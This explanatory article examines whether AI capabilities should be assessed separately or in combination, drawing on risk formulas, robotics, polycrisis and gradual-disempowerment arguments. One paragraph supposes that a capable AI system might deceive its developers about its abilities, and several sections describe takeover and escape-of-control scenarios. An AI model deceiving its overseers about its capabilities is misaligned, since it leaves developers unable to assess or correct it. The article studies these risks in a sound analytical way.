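# Judging AI capabilities one by one or together: perception, combined threats and risk assessment

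## What it means to judge AI capabilities separately or together

Artificial intelligence (AI) advances in many areas at once, mostly in small steps. One program transcribes speech a little better than last year's, and another picks out objects in photographs that older programs missed. To judge how dangerous the technology is, researchers, companies and governments can assess each advance by itself or ask what the advances make possible together. The two approaches can give very different answers, and people who work on AI risk disagree about which to trust more.

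Suppose one AI system turns spoken orders into written instructions, a second recognises objects in camera images, and a third steers a machine, such as a wheeled cart with a gripper, to whatever coordinates it receives. An assessor who tests them one at a time will find little to worry about, because the speech system cannot touch anything, the recogniser only labels pictures, and the cart goes where a person tells it to go. When the three are connected, the cart can fetch whatever a speaker names from a room that nobody mapped for it. None of the systems has this ability alone, so the separate tests did not measure it. The combined system is also less reliable than any of its parts. If each part works nine times in ten and their failures are unrelated, the cart completes the errand about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729).

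Engineers have built such machines. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how Google's RT-2 model of July 2023 moved a can of cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift on request. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest such model this November.

Piecemeal judgement means assessing each advance or capability by itself, without asking what it makes possible together with the others. A combined capability is something that one system, or several together, can do by using two or more capabilities in one task, as the cart does when it fetches.

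### How the field split and came together again

Some early AI research already combined separate capabilities. Between 1966 and 1972, the Stanford Research Institute developed a mobile robot with cameras and touch sensors. The Computer History Museum's *Shakey* describes how the robot used advances in computer vision, language processing and planning to follow instructions such as "push the block off the platform".

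AI research began to split into separate areas in the 1970s, according to *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again* by the philosopher and AI researcher Sloman (2006). As the number of researchers grew and the problems turned out to have deep sub-problems, people could barely keep up with their own area, so they formed communities with their own methods, conferences and journals. Most newcomers were graduates of other disciplines and read what their supervisors read. Failed predictions divided the field further, because researchers repeatedly blamed their tools and switched to new ones, and each switch created another faction. Sloman was not sure that anyone could combine the results into one human-like system.

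In *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, Brachman (2006) thought that splitting AI into specialties could defeat the field's purpose. On this view, intelligence comes from many components that are not intelligent alone but produce intelligent behaviour together, and a field of specialists had left no place for studying how the components interact. Brachman wrote this as a hope for AI, but someone concerned with risk could take it as a warning, since tests of the components would not reveal what the whole can do.

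Each specialty also had its own benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing systems on a fixed set of tasks. Image researchers had theirs, most famously the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, and language researchers had others. Even within robotics, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), engineers traditionally designed and tuned perception, planning and control independently.

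The fields of AI began to reunite when they adopted a shared method. Karpathy (2021), in *The ongoing consolidation in AI is incredible*, recalled that about a decade earlier vision, speech, language and reinforcement learning (training by reward) had been so different that a specialist in one could not read papers in another. By 2021 nearly all of them used the Transformer, a neural-network design Google introduced in 2017. A Transformer works on sequences, and it matters little whether they consist of words, image patches, pieces of speech, or records of a situation, an action and the reward that followed. An improvement for one kind of sequence therefore often carries over to the others.

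*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) distinguishes two developments: researchers in different areas were already using the same approach, and they were starting to use the same models, trained on language and images together. Robot control was added later. *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traces a path from models for one kind of data to models for images and text, and then to models that also produce movements.

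A general-purpose model, one that can perform many kinds of task, changes the assessor's job because it may have several capabilities, such as speech, vision and control, from the start. When these belonged to separate programs, somebody had to decide to connect them, and doing so took visible work.

### Capability, threat model and risk assessment

A capability is something an AI system can do to a stated standard, such as translating a text or finding a software flaw. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds in its glossary that the performance holds "in specific conditions". These conditions matter because a model that finds flaws when it can run the software may find far fewer when it can only read the code. They include affordances, which are the resources and opportunities to act that people give a system, such as internet access or a robot arm.

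People can change those conditions after a developer has finished its tests. For example, a user may combine the model with other software or AI systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes "scaffolds", programs that prompt a model to make a plan and carry it out step by step with tools such as a web browser. Improving the scaffold or using several AI systems together increases what the system can do without changing the model. One of the paper's examples is an agent that helped synthesise chemicals by searching the web and writing code to operate laboratory robots.

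A threat model connects an AI capability to a risk by describing, step by step, how a particular harm could come about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists some threat models that are common among major AI developers, in which their products could help someone build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research. Payment fraud is a more modest example. A criminal finds out who at a company approves payments, writes to that person in the style of a manager, and moves the money on before the bank reacts. AI might help with the research and the writing but not with moving the money. The threat model still has to include that last step, because the theft can't succeed without it.

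Risk assessment aims to establish how likely a potential harm is and how severe it would be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives it two uses, ranking risks and deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold that demands action. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, an effective approach combines building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm with estimating the likelihood and severity of each. Judging capabilities one by one can cause errors in either step. Analysts may miss a scenario that needs two capabilities from different fields, or they may include it but calculate its probability as if the two capabilities were independent.

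### Three ways in which parts make a whole

Safety engineers use fault trees to show how failures combine. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as damage to a reactor core, and works back to the failures that could lead to it. It joins failures with an AND gate if all of them must occur, and with an OR gate if any one is enough. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of the method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors.

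An AND gate describes a conjunctive risk: a harm that happens only if every one of several conditions holds. The payment fraud is conjunctive. An OR gate describes a disjunctive risk, a harm that happens if at least one condition holds. A company that criminals can rob by forged email, by cloned voice or by fake invoice faces a disjunctive risk of being robbed. If the conditions are independent, meaning that the truth of one does not change the probability of another, the formulas are

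P(all) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The second formula uses the fact that at least one condition holds unless all of them fail. If three conditions each have a probability of 0.3, the chance that all hold is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. The chance that all fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, which leaves 0.657 for at least one. The first result is a remote possibility, while the second is a likely event, about 24 times as probable. Assessors who agree on the probability of every condition can therefore reach very different overall estimates if they place the gates differently.

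Independence is a strong assumption, and it is doubtful for AI. If the three conditions always hold or fail together, the chance of all three is 0.3, eleven times the figure from the formula, and the chance of at least one is also 0.3, less than half of 0.657. Treating linked conditions as independent thus understates a conjunctive risk and overstates a disjunctive one. The history above supplies a reason to expect links: when many areas share a method, an advance can lift several capabilities at once. Threat models have links of their own. Jackson and colleagues use the example of a cyberattack in several stages, where the later stages depend on success in the earlier ones. For such cases analysts multiply conditional probabilities:

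P(A and B and C) = P(A) · P(B given A) · P(C given A and B)

If the first of three stages has a 0.3 probability of success, and each later stage has a 0.8 probability once the previous one has succeeded, the probability that all three succeed is 0.192. That is about seven times the 0.027 that results from treating the stages as independent, each with a 0.3 probability.

Some parts strengthen each other, and neither gate captures that. A synergistic risk is a risk from two or more hazards together that exceeds the sum of their separate risks. In an invented example, one AI tool imitates a manager's writing style and another works out who approves payments. Fraudsters with only the first tool cost a company £20,000 a year, because most of their messages reach the wrong people. Fraudsters with only the second write clumsy messages and cost the company £10,000. Fraudsters with both tools cost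 it £150,000. The separate risks add up to £30,000, so the other £120,000 comes from combining the tools. Nobody can calculate that amount from the two separate figures, so somebody has to examine the tools in joint use.

The invented figure could just as easily have been low. Suppose the bank holds every large transfer for two days and phones the company. The hold is then a bottleneck, a part that limits the whole however strong the other parts are, and the two tools together might cost the company little more than £30,000.

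Conjunctive harms, which occur only when every necessary part is present, support both sides of the argument. Each part alone does no harm, so any harm the parts do together exceeds the sum of their separate harms. But the chance that all the parts come together cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely one. A debater can present either fact as if it settled the question.

### Judging across areas and judging across time

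Piecemeal judgement can mean two things that are easy to confuse. An assessor can judge different capabilities separately at one point in time, for example by covering language, vision and robot control in three separate reports, with no cross-references. An assessor can also compare each new version of a system only with the previous version.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model finds a planted software flaw in 10% of attempts, and that each of the next ten versions adds five percentage points. A company that investigates only jumps of ten points or more will never investigate, even as the rate climbs to 60%. This problem arises within a single area, because the company compares each version only with the one before it, so the baseline rises with every release. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies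 already pose. The same problem can arise there if assessors keep adding the latest release to the baseline. People also move the baseline when they stop calling a solved problem AI.

The habit of judging capabilities one by one and the habit of comparing them only with recent results can each occur without the other. A committee may study cyberattacks, biology and persuasion together every spring but compare the results only with last spring's, in which case it needs an older baseline. A specialist may chart twenty years of progress in speech recognition without ever asking what speech recognition adds to a robot. Answering that question requires input from a colleague in another field.

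The two can also compound. In the earlier example, a harm needs three independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.3. Once one condition has come true, its probability becomes 1, so the chance of the harm rises from 0.027 to 0.09. A second raises it to 0.3, and the third makes the harm certain. To someone who watches only one area, each event looks equally minor, even though the last one adds 0.7 to the probability of the harm.

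### Where the views part

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* contains support for both main views. It warns that numerical forecasts may leave out what people could achieve by combining AI systems, which is a reason to judge capabilities together. It also holds that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it, not from the breadth of tasks at which it matches humans. This favours examining particular capabilities over asking how general a system is.

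Much of the disagreement is about how capabilities combine to cause harm. If the worst harms require every step in a long chain to succeed, they are improbable because the probabilities of the steps multiply, and blocking one step is enough to prevent them. If many different routes lead to the same harm, their small probabilities add up, and closing one route achieves little. People also disagree about whether the necessary capabilities will arrive together. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some difficult tasks and failing at simpler ones. Someone who expects these weaknesses to last will see many bottlenecks, while someone who expects shared methods to fix them will expect the conditions for harm to be met one after another.

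The views also differ on how human judgement goes wrong. People who assess parts separately may overlook what the parts do jointly, while those who assess the whole may overestimate the probability of a vivid, detailed story that depends on many conditions. Experiments could help determine which error is more common and which does more harm. They could also help determine whether testers can find dangerous combinations in advance, given that users may assemble them from pieces that passed every test.

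## The case that separate judgement hides a larger threat

People who worry about combinations of AI capabilities rely on a short argument. They seldom write it out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Some grave harm requires a set of capabilities, and the harm does not happen while any of them is missing.
2. The capabilities in the set develop in different areas, and people judge each one by the yardstick of its own area.
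3. That yardstick shows how far the one capability has come, but not how much of the rest of the set already exists.
4. At some point an advance of ordinary size supplies the last missing capability.
5. So the danger can rise sharply while every separate measure shows ordinary progress.

Steps 1 to 4 are premises. The conclusion is only that danger *can* rise this way, so one realistic case would make it true without making it important.

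The rise can happen even if no final missing capability arrives suddenly. For example, a harmful task might have five stages that each need a different capability, with failures at each stage independent of the others. An AI system at first succeeds at each stage in half of its attempts, and its success rate at each stage then rises by ten percentage points a year.

| | Success at each stage | Success at the whole task | Gain over the year before |
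|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 3% | |
| Year 1 | 60% | 8% | 5 points |
| Year 2 | 70% | 17% | 9 points |
| Year 3 | 80% | 33% | 16 points |
| Year 4 | 90% | 59% | 26 points |

Five specialists, one for each capability, would report the same modest gain every year for four years. Over the same period, the system would go from almost always failing at the whole task to succeeding more than half the time.

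Capabilities rarely improve so evenly. Suppose instead that the system manages four of the stages nine times in ten and the fifth only one time in ten. It then completes the task in 6.6% of attempts. A ten-point gain in the weak capability doubles that figure to 13.1%, while a ten-point gain in one of the strong capabilities raises it only to 7.3%. These two gains look identical on the specialists' charts, and nobody can tell which matters more without knowing the state of all five capabilities.

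Separate judgement hides the larger threat only from people who never consider the five success rates together, because anyone who multiplies them can predict the rise.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise fits some harms better than others. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace ways in which AI could contribute to human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. For an AI system that acts on its own, they examine capability together with four other properties: autonomy (how far it chooses and carries out steps without approval), access to channels for affecting the world, persistence over time, and strategic competence (skill at anticipating and adapting to people who resist). They do not treat these properties as a checklist, because a system with little autonomy can still help a malicious person, and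 one brief action can do lasting damage.

Many harms, then, do not require a fixed set of AI capabilities, because a person can often supply what the AI lacks. For example, a fraudster can move the stolen money by hand. This makes the idea of a "last missing capability" less exact, since nobody can say in advance which capability that will be. It is not very reassuring, though, because several different sets would be enough, and the harm can occur once any one of them is complete.

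Autonomy, access and persistence also differ from capability in that people grant them. If an office gives a well-tested assistant the password to its payment system, the assistant can do more, but its benchmark scores stay the same. The third premise is most convincing in cases like this, where the last part of the combined threat is a permission rather than an advance in AI.

The second premise was truer before general-purpose models brought the separate fields back together. Still, a company can test many abilities of one model without testing them in combination, and developers mostly set their danger thresholds one area at a time. Sienicki and Sienicki add that benchmarks sample particular tasks and may leave out the tools, users, permissions and combinations of components found in real use. They caution that these gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous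 ability exists.

The fourth premise is the weakest because it is a forecast that the other premises don't support. The last capability might require a breakthrough so large that everyone notices, or it might never come. The argument also requires the final step to happen faster than people can respond. Sienicki and Sienicki express this by comparing the usual interval between important changes to AI systems with the time people need to assess a change and react. They point out that safeguards need not fail even when the interval is shorter, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a company can postpone a release until it is ready.

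### When the parts meet in one machine

Robotics is one example where the last missing capability could arrive very quickly. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, examines what might happen if robots were combined with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Its greatest concern is robots that move around freely, handle objects with dexterity and carry enough computing power to run an AGI model on board.

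Customers have ordinary reasons to want each of these features. A household robot is more useful if it can climb stairs or load a dishwasher. A safety inspector could approve every feature on its merits, and by the time AGI existed there might be millions of such robots in homes, warehouses and streets. They might then be, in the paper's phrase, "one software update or hack away" from serving an attacker. That change would require no advance in robotics, so it would not appear in a report on progress in robotics.

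The worst case in the paper is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area, while driverless cars block the highways to emergency services and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work nearby, and the ports handle a third of America's container shipping. The attack would require AGI to exist, capable robots to be common, many of them to share a security flaw, and someone to want to carry it out. Vermeer and colleagues don't estimate the probability of any of this, but their example does show that the completed-set argument describes a possible sequence of events, in which the hardware is already in place and the software can arrive overnight.

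Most of their remedies work by keeping the set of capabilities incomplete. Regulators could forbid AGI in the programs that control robots and allow only narrow AI trained for navigation and the task at hand. They could also let robots receive software only through a cable at an authorised charging station. Designers could follow the principle of least functionality from computer security, under which a machine gets only the features its job requires and its maker has to justify any extra ones. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can't do much, for example, and a robot without the computing power to run a large model is also less useful to an attacker, whatever its hands can do.

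Yet the paper predicts that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and suggests that existing security practice, properly applied, could handle much of the danger. It identifies few if any combinations of features that could be banned without economic loss, because the combinations that make a robot dangerous also make it worth buying. It proposes banning generally capable robots with weapons and AGI from all civilian use. For most other machines, it proposes rules that depend on the place, so that a robot allowed in a kitchen might still be kept out of a military command centre.

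A set of AI abilities can be dangerous even if none of them is as impressive as AGI. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, several moderate abilities may support effective action when a suitable workflow combines them. In their account, retrieved information can support a plan, memory preserves earlier results, and a tool carries out a proposed step in the world. They therefore want assessors to examine the whole arrangement, which often includes the model, the program that controls it, and its memory, tools, passwords and surroundings. Their argument is a reason to measure how much the abilities gain from one another, but the paper reports no experiment that does so.

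### When developers do not recognise what they have built

The people who assemble a powerful system may not notice how powerful it is. There is not yet an established science for measuring whether a system could change the world in ways that people could no longer stop, so developers have to interpret their test results by intuition. Psychologists have documented several ways in which such intuitions go wrong.

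In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer described the illusion of control, in which people expect to succeed more often than the objective odds justify. Presson and Benassi reviewed 53 experiments on such illusions in 1996. The bias matters here because, by definition, the makers of an AI system of this kind cannot control it. Another bias is scope insensitivity. When people judge the value of a public good by feel, their answers change little even when its size changes by orders of magnitude. A developer with this bias might react in much the same way to a system that could disrupt a continent as to one that could disrupt a town.

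Developers who fail to recognise how powerful their system is have probably also misunderstood what it will try to do, so they may release a powerful system with goals they did not intend. A sufficiently capable system might even deceive them about its abilities. To do this, it would need some understanding of its own development and some social skill. Developers could build these in deliberately, or the training process could happen to reward them.

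Suspicion may not be enough to stop a project either. Teams often put more effort into a failing project because of what they have already put into it, and researchers have found this in software development. People also come to like what they see often, as Bornstein's 1989 review of 208 experiments found, and developers see their own system every day. Most people believe they are less at risk than their peers of misfortunes such as cancer or divorce, and a developer might think the same way about AI accidents.

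This account is plausible, but it applies to AI developers mainly by analogy, because few of the experiments behind it involved experts assessing a technology they had built. The biases also don't always make people underestimate danger. Someone who is insensitive to scale can overestimate a small danger as easily as underestimate a huge one, and false alarms do harm too, by depriving people of benefits.

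### When the parts meet in society

Different AI systems, run by different people for different purposes, might also each do limited damage that combines, even if the capabilities never come together in one machine.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe, typically brought about by an AI far more intelligent than people. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions accumulate and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor together alter the planet.

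Kasirzadeh borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance in one part can spread to others, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid, and feedback may amplify it. If enough disturbances accumulate, the system can cross a threshold beyond which a small push changes its whole state, as a pane of glass under increasing pressure eventually shatters. Separate judgement could mislead here because the last push may be no larger than the earlier ones, so an investigator who studies only that push will not find out why the system broke.

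She illustrates the idea with an imagined 2040. Fake images and tailored propaganda have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society still functions until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. The markets, already unstable, crash, and people who no longer trust official information cannot agree on what has happened or what to do. Riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The attack destroys a society that might have survived it without the earlier damage.

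In this account, the combined threat arises when a shock hits a weakened society, and the shock need not involve a new AI capability. This version of the original argument no longer requires one system to have every ability, but it adds the claim that institutions will keep losing strength faster than they recover it.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a more specific account of why the harms would make each other worse. Bales divides the case into three claims. The first is that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth. The second is that these harms will interact, making the combined risk much greater than the sum of the separate risks. The third is that the total harm will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

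Bales's case for interaction relies mainly on the idea that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with others. Inequality and unemployment can turn people against the existing order and weaken the state. Disinformation makes it harder to agree that a problem exists. Rich people can pay to avoid many of the effects, for instance by using private hospitals, so those with the most power to act may have the least reason to. An emergency also uses up staff and money that another emergency needs. Bales recalls that Covid at times left British hospitals with little spare capacity for anything else.

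Suppose a national agency can handle 100 serious incidents a month. AI-assisted fraud causes 60 a month, and AI-assisted sabotage of hospitals and power plants causes another 60. Two analysts who each study only one of these threats, and measure it correctly, will both conclude that the agency can cope. But together the threats leave 20 incidents a month unanswered, and if the backlog carries over, it reaches 240 within a year.

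Bales deliberately limits his starting scenario by assuming that many governments and companies continue to share power, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI pursues a boundless goal. These assumptions exclude the usual scenario of a sudden takeover at the outset, but a takeover could still happen later. An AI that might fail to seize control of a healthy society could succeed in one where institutions had stopped working and AI systems already ran much of the economy. The threat from one powerful system and the threat from a weakened society could therefore be parts of the same sequence of events.

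### How incremental progress could remove human influence

A society can also lose control of its future without any breakdown. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI which improves only step by step, and never conspires against anyone, could still leave people permanently without influence. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, at least roughly, but nothing guarantees that they will.
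2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect each other, so that a company with more economic power, for example, can buy more political influence and then use it to grow richer.
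6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even unable to secure what they need to live.

The argument is most developed for the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for more than a century. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they expect to be paid, and their customers have money because they too do work that somebody needs. If AI does that work more cheaply, workers no longer receive most of the money, and producers have less reason to make what workers want to buy.

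No one has to intend this. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to a faster rival. Companies can copy an AI worker for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but have few equivalent obligations when they use AI. Young people who expect a profession to disappear don't train for it, which leaves employers more dependent on AI and makes the expectation come true. Each choice looks sensible to the person who makes it, and an assessor who examined them one by one might approve them all.

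Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people would notice and stop the process in time. First, pressures in one system affect the others. Voters might use the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from AI can use their money to change both the law and public opinion. Second, the early stage may feel like success. In what they call relative disempowerment, GDP rises and people grow richer through investments or state benefits, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them, would come later if at all.

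The size of the threat depends largely on whether AI replaces people or makes them more productive. Earlier machines automated narrow tasks, and people could move into other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may differ because it could outperform people at nearly all mental work, including the new jobs. Bales mentions the possibility that higher productivity and new kinds of task will keep up the demand for labour, perhaps after a painful adjustment. A sceptic could also question how much good treatment depends on being useful, since rich countries support retired people whose labour the economy no longer needs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners can vote and that working taxpayers fund their pensions, and that they expect both of these supports to weaken. History does not settle the question because, as they acknowledge, no one has yet seen a society that could do without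 human work.

### Harm that no single answer contains

The most recent of these arguments concerns conversations. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, start from the fact that platforms often check posts one at a time. Every post in a feed may be acceptable while the feed as a whole shows someone only one point of view. Feedback also changes what people do next. Li, Jiang and Liu cite a 2021 study by Brady and colleagues, which found that users who won approval for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it later.

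A chatbot could create a similar pattern. Suppose someone repeatedly asks it whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is kind, plausible and within the rules. Over weeks, the chatbot keeps confirming the same interpretation and learns which explanations the user accepts, while the user confides more and more. Undue agreement, loss of privacy and manipulation could then reinforce one another, even though a reviewer would approve each reply on its own. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on such a history. They say people overlook these harms because there is no dramatic event to notice, other influences on the person make the cause hard to establish, and a slow change in someone's judgement is harder to score than a forbidden answer.

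They do not claim that long use of AI is harmful in general, and the evidence they cite would not support that. Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2026 that three weeks with an overly agreeable AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with human company. But Fang and colleagues, who followed chatbot users for four weeks, found that the kind of chatbot or conversation they assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but that might be because unhappy people use chatbots more. Researchers can therefore use the example of social media to choose what to measure, but they don't yet know what they will find.

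### Objections and replies

One objection is that AI may never acquire the full set of capabilities. In the example above, four excellent capabilities and a poor one gave a success rate of under 7%, and a capability that stayed at zero would keep that rate at zero. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) analyses an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It uses these premises to classify "survival stories", in which humanity lasts into the far future. An obstacle that permanently kept AI from becoming so powerful would make the first premise false, so the argument would fail.

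In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to reply that this model is too simple. An obstacle to extremely powerful AI blocks the decisive route, but not the accumulative route, which does not need such AI. Kulveit and colleagues could make the same point, since the process they fear is driven by steady improvement in AI.

This reply works, but the social arguments also depend on several claims all being true. In Bales's argument, the harms must occur, amplify each other and together do damage from which humanity never recovers. If a reader gives the first claim a probability of 0.8, the second 0.5 if the first holds, and the third 0.05 if both do, the probability of all three is 0.02. Nearly all the doubt is about the last claim, which also has the least evidence behind it. Bales would not be troubled by that figure,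 since 2% is high enough to deserve attention when the outcome is as bad as extinction. He compares his work to NASA's planning for a space mission, which considers any failure plausible enough to deserve attention, not only those that are bound to happen.

Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and that Covid showed how fast a local crisis becomes a global one. This explains why a collapse might spread everywhere but not why it would be permanent, and most of what Covid interrupted started again. Sienicki and Sienicki take a stricter view, that severe disruption is not evidence of permanent loss and that anyone who predicts permanent loss has to show why the survivors could not rebuild.

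Defences also combine, which may be the more serious difficulty, since a defender who blocks one stage of a conjunctive harm prevents all of it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the connections between components create opportunities for protection, and that one safeguard can make up for another, as when limiting a system's permissions makes it easier to monitor. They also note that AI helps defenders find software flaws and detect intrusions. Bales admits that harms can cancel each other, as when a dramatic accident leads to strict regulation that prevents other harms. He sets such cases aside because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong. That is a fair way to explore a danger, but his paper therefore cannot show whether harmful interactions outnumber helpful ones.

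The best answer from those who hold this view is that defences may fail together. Three independent barriers that each fail one time in ten let through one attack in a thousand. If a single flaw disables all three, the figure can be as high as one in ten. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the failure of one critical barrier can open a route that improvements elsewhere do not close, which is also why they distrust overall safety scores. Vermeer and colleagues worry about a weakness that many robots share. In the social version, the harms weaken the defences directly, because a government busy with one emergency has fewer people to send to the next. Anyone who appeals to layers of defence therefore has to check what the layers have in common, though none of this shows that attackers will usually win.

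Slow accumulation is also hard to test. Kasirzadeh's sketch of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries, so it fits both good and bad years and predicts very little. She also leaves others to determine the level at which accumulated harm becomes critical. Her defence is that the complexity is real and a simpler model would only conceal it, and she proposes monitoring for early warning signs and using computer simulations of how disruptions spread. Li and colleagues say that difficulty of measurement is a reason to design better studies rather than to give the concern a lower priority. They answer the complaint that long studies cost too much and delay useful products by saying that the evidence should match the use. A tool for a single task, they say, needs far less study than a chatbot sold as a lasting personal adviser.

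Some of these claims are easier to test than others. A laboratory can connect several AI tools and measure within days what they achieve together, so the version of the argument about a single system can gain or lose support quickly. Gradual disempowerment makes a prediction that economists could check over years. Kulveit and colleagues expect the first sign to be a fall in labour's share of GDP during an economic boom. If AI came to do most mental work and that share still stayed near 60%, they would have to explain why.

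## The case for assessing AI one task at a time

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of influence that would begin when people put AI to work. The main rival view also starts with how people use AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that it will change society through the same slow process as earlier inventions. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is minor. On this view, AI's benefits and risks arise when people use it, so an assessor learns most by examining particular uses.

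In this view, a task is a whole job in its real setting, such as deciding which hospital patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One job may need several capabilities, so someone who holds this view can agree that separate scores for speech, vision and planning are of little use for judging a machine that uses all three. The disagreement is about whether to go further and judge AI as a whole.

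### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The examples in this table come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models, the AI behind chatbots | Hardware, cost, and a tendency to crowd around popular ideas |
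| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Unreliable results, and the cost of learning from real mistakes |
| Adoption | People and firms start to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Habits, and the time it takes to learn a product's limits |
| Diffusion | Organisations, norms and laws adapt | Software tailored to each user | Redesigning workplaces and agreeing on new rules |

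An advance can pass quickly through one stage and get stuck in the next. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades because developers could not let the cars make unlimited mistakes on real roads.

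Electricity was held up at a later stage, when factories adopted it. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

If AI follows this pattern, gaining the last missing capability only starts a slow process. Someone still has to build a product, and customers have to find it worth using. At each step, people can notice a danger and respond. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

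### Why consequential tasks need their own analysis

Narayanan and Kapoor analyse highly consequential tasks separately because they expect caution to slow AI most where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 ways organisations use predictions about people to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these organisations still relied on simple, decades-old statistical models.

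Epic's tool for predicting sepsis shows why assessors might be careful. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it could score well by repeating what doctors already knew. A general score for medical AI would not have revealed this flaw.

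An average over many tasks can also mislead. We can know that most lawyers use AI without knowing whether they use it to sort their mail or to plan their cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think even a single domain is often too broad a category, because risks may vary more between the tasks in a domain than between domains. A regulator who labels all of insurance "high-risk" treats an insurer that uses AI to reject claims the same as one that uses it only to read scanned forms.

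They want regulation to follow when new consequential uses appear, citing the Flash Crash of 2010. Automated trading probably contributed to that sudden fall in share prices, which led to new curbs such as circuit breakers that halt trading. Learning from failure in this way works well when a failure is small enough to recover from, but people who fear combined threats are worried about failures too large for that.

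### Harm from harmless steps

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that harmless capabilities can combine into something harmful. In their main example, an attacker uses AI to scan social media, pick an employee who has shared personal details, write that person a convincing email, and then exploit the account. The harm depends on how the attacker combines these steps, none of which is malicious in itself. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing request from a fraudulent one.

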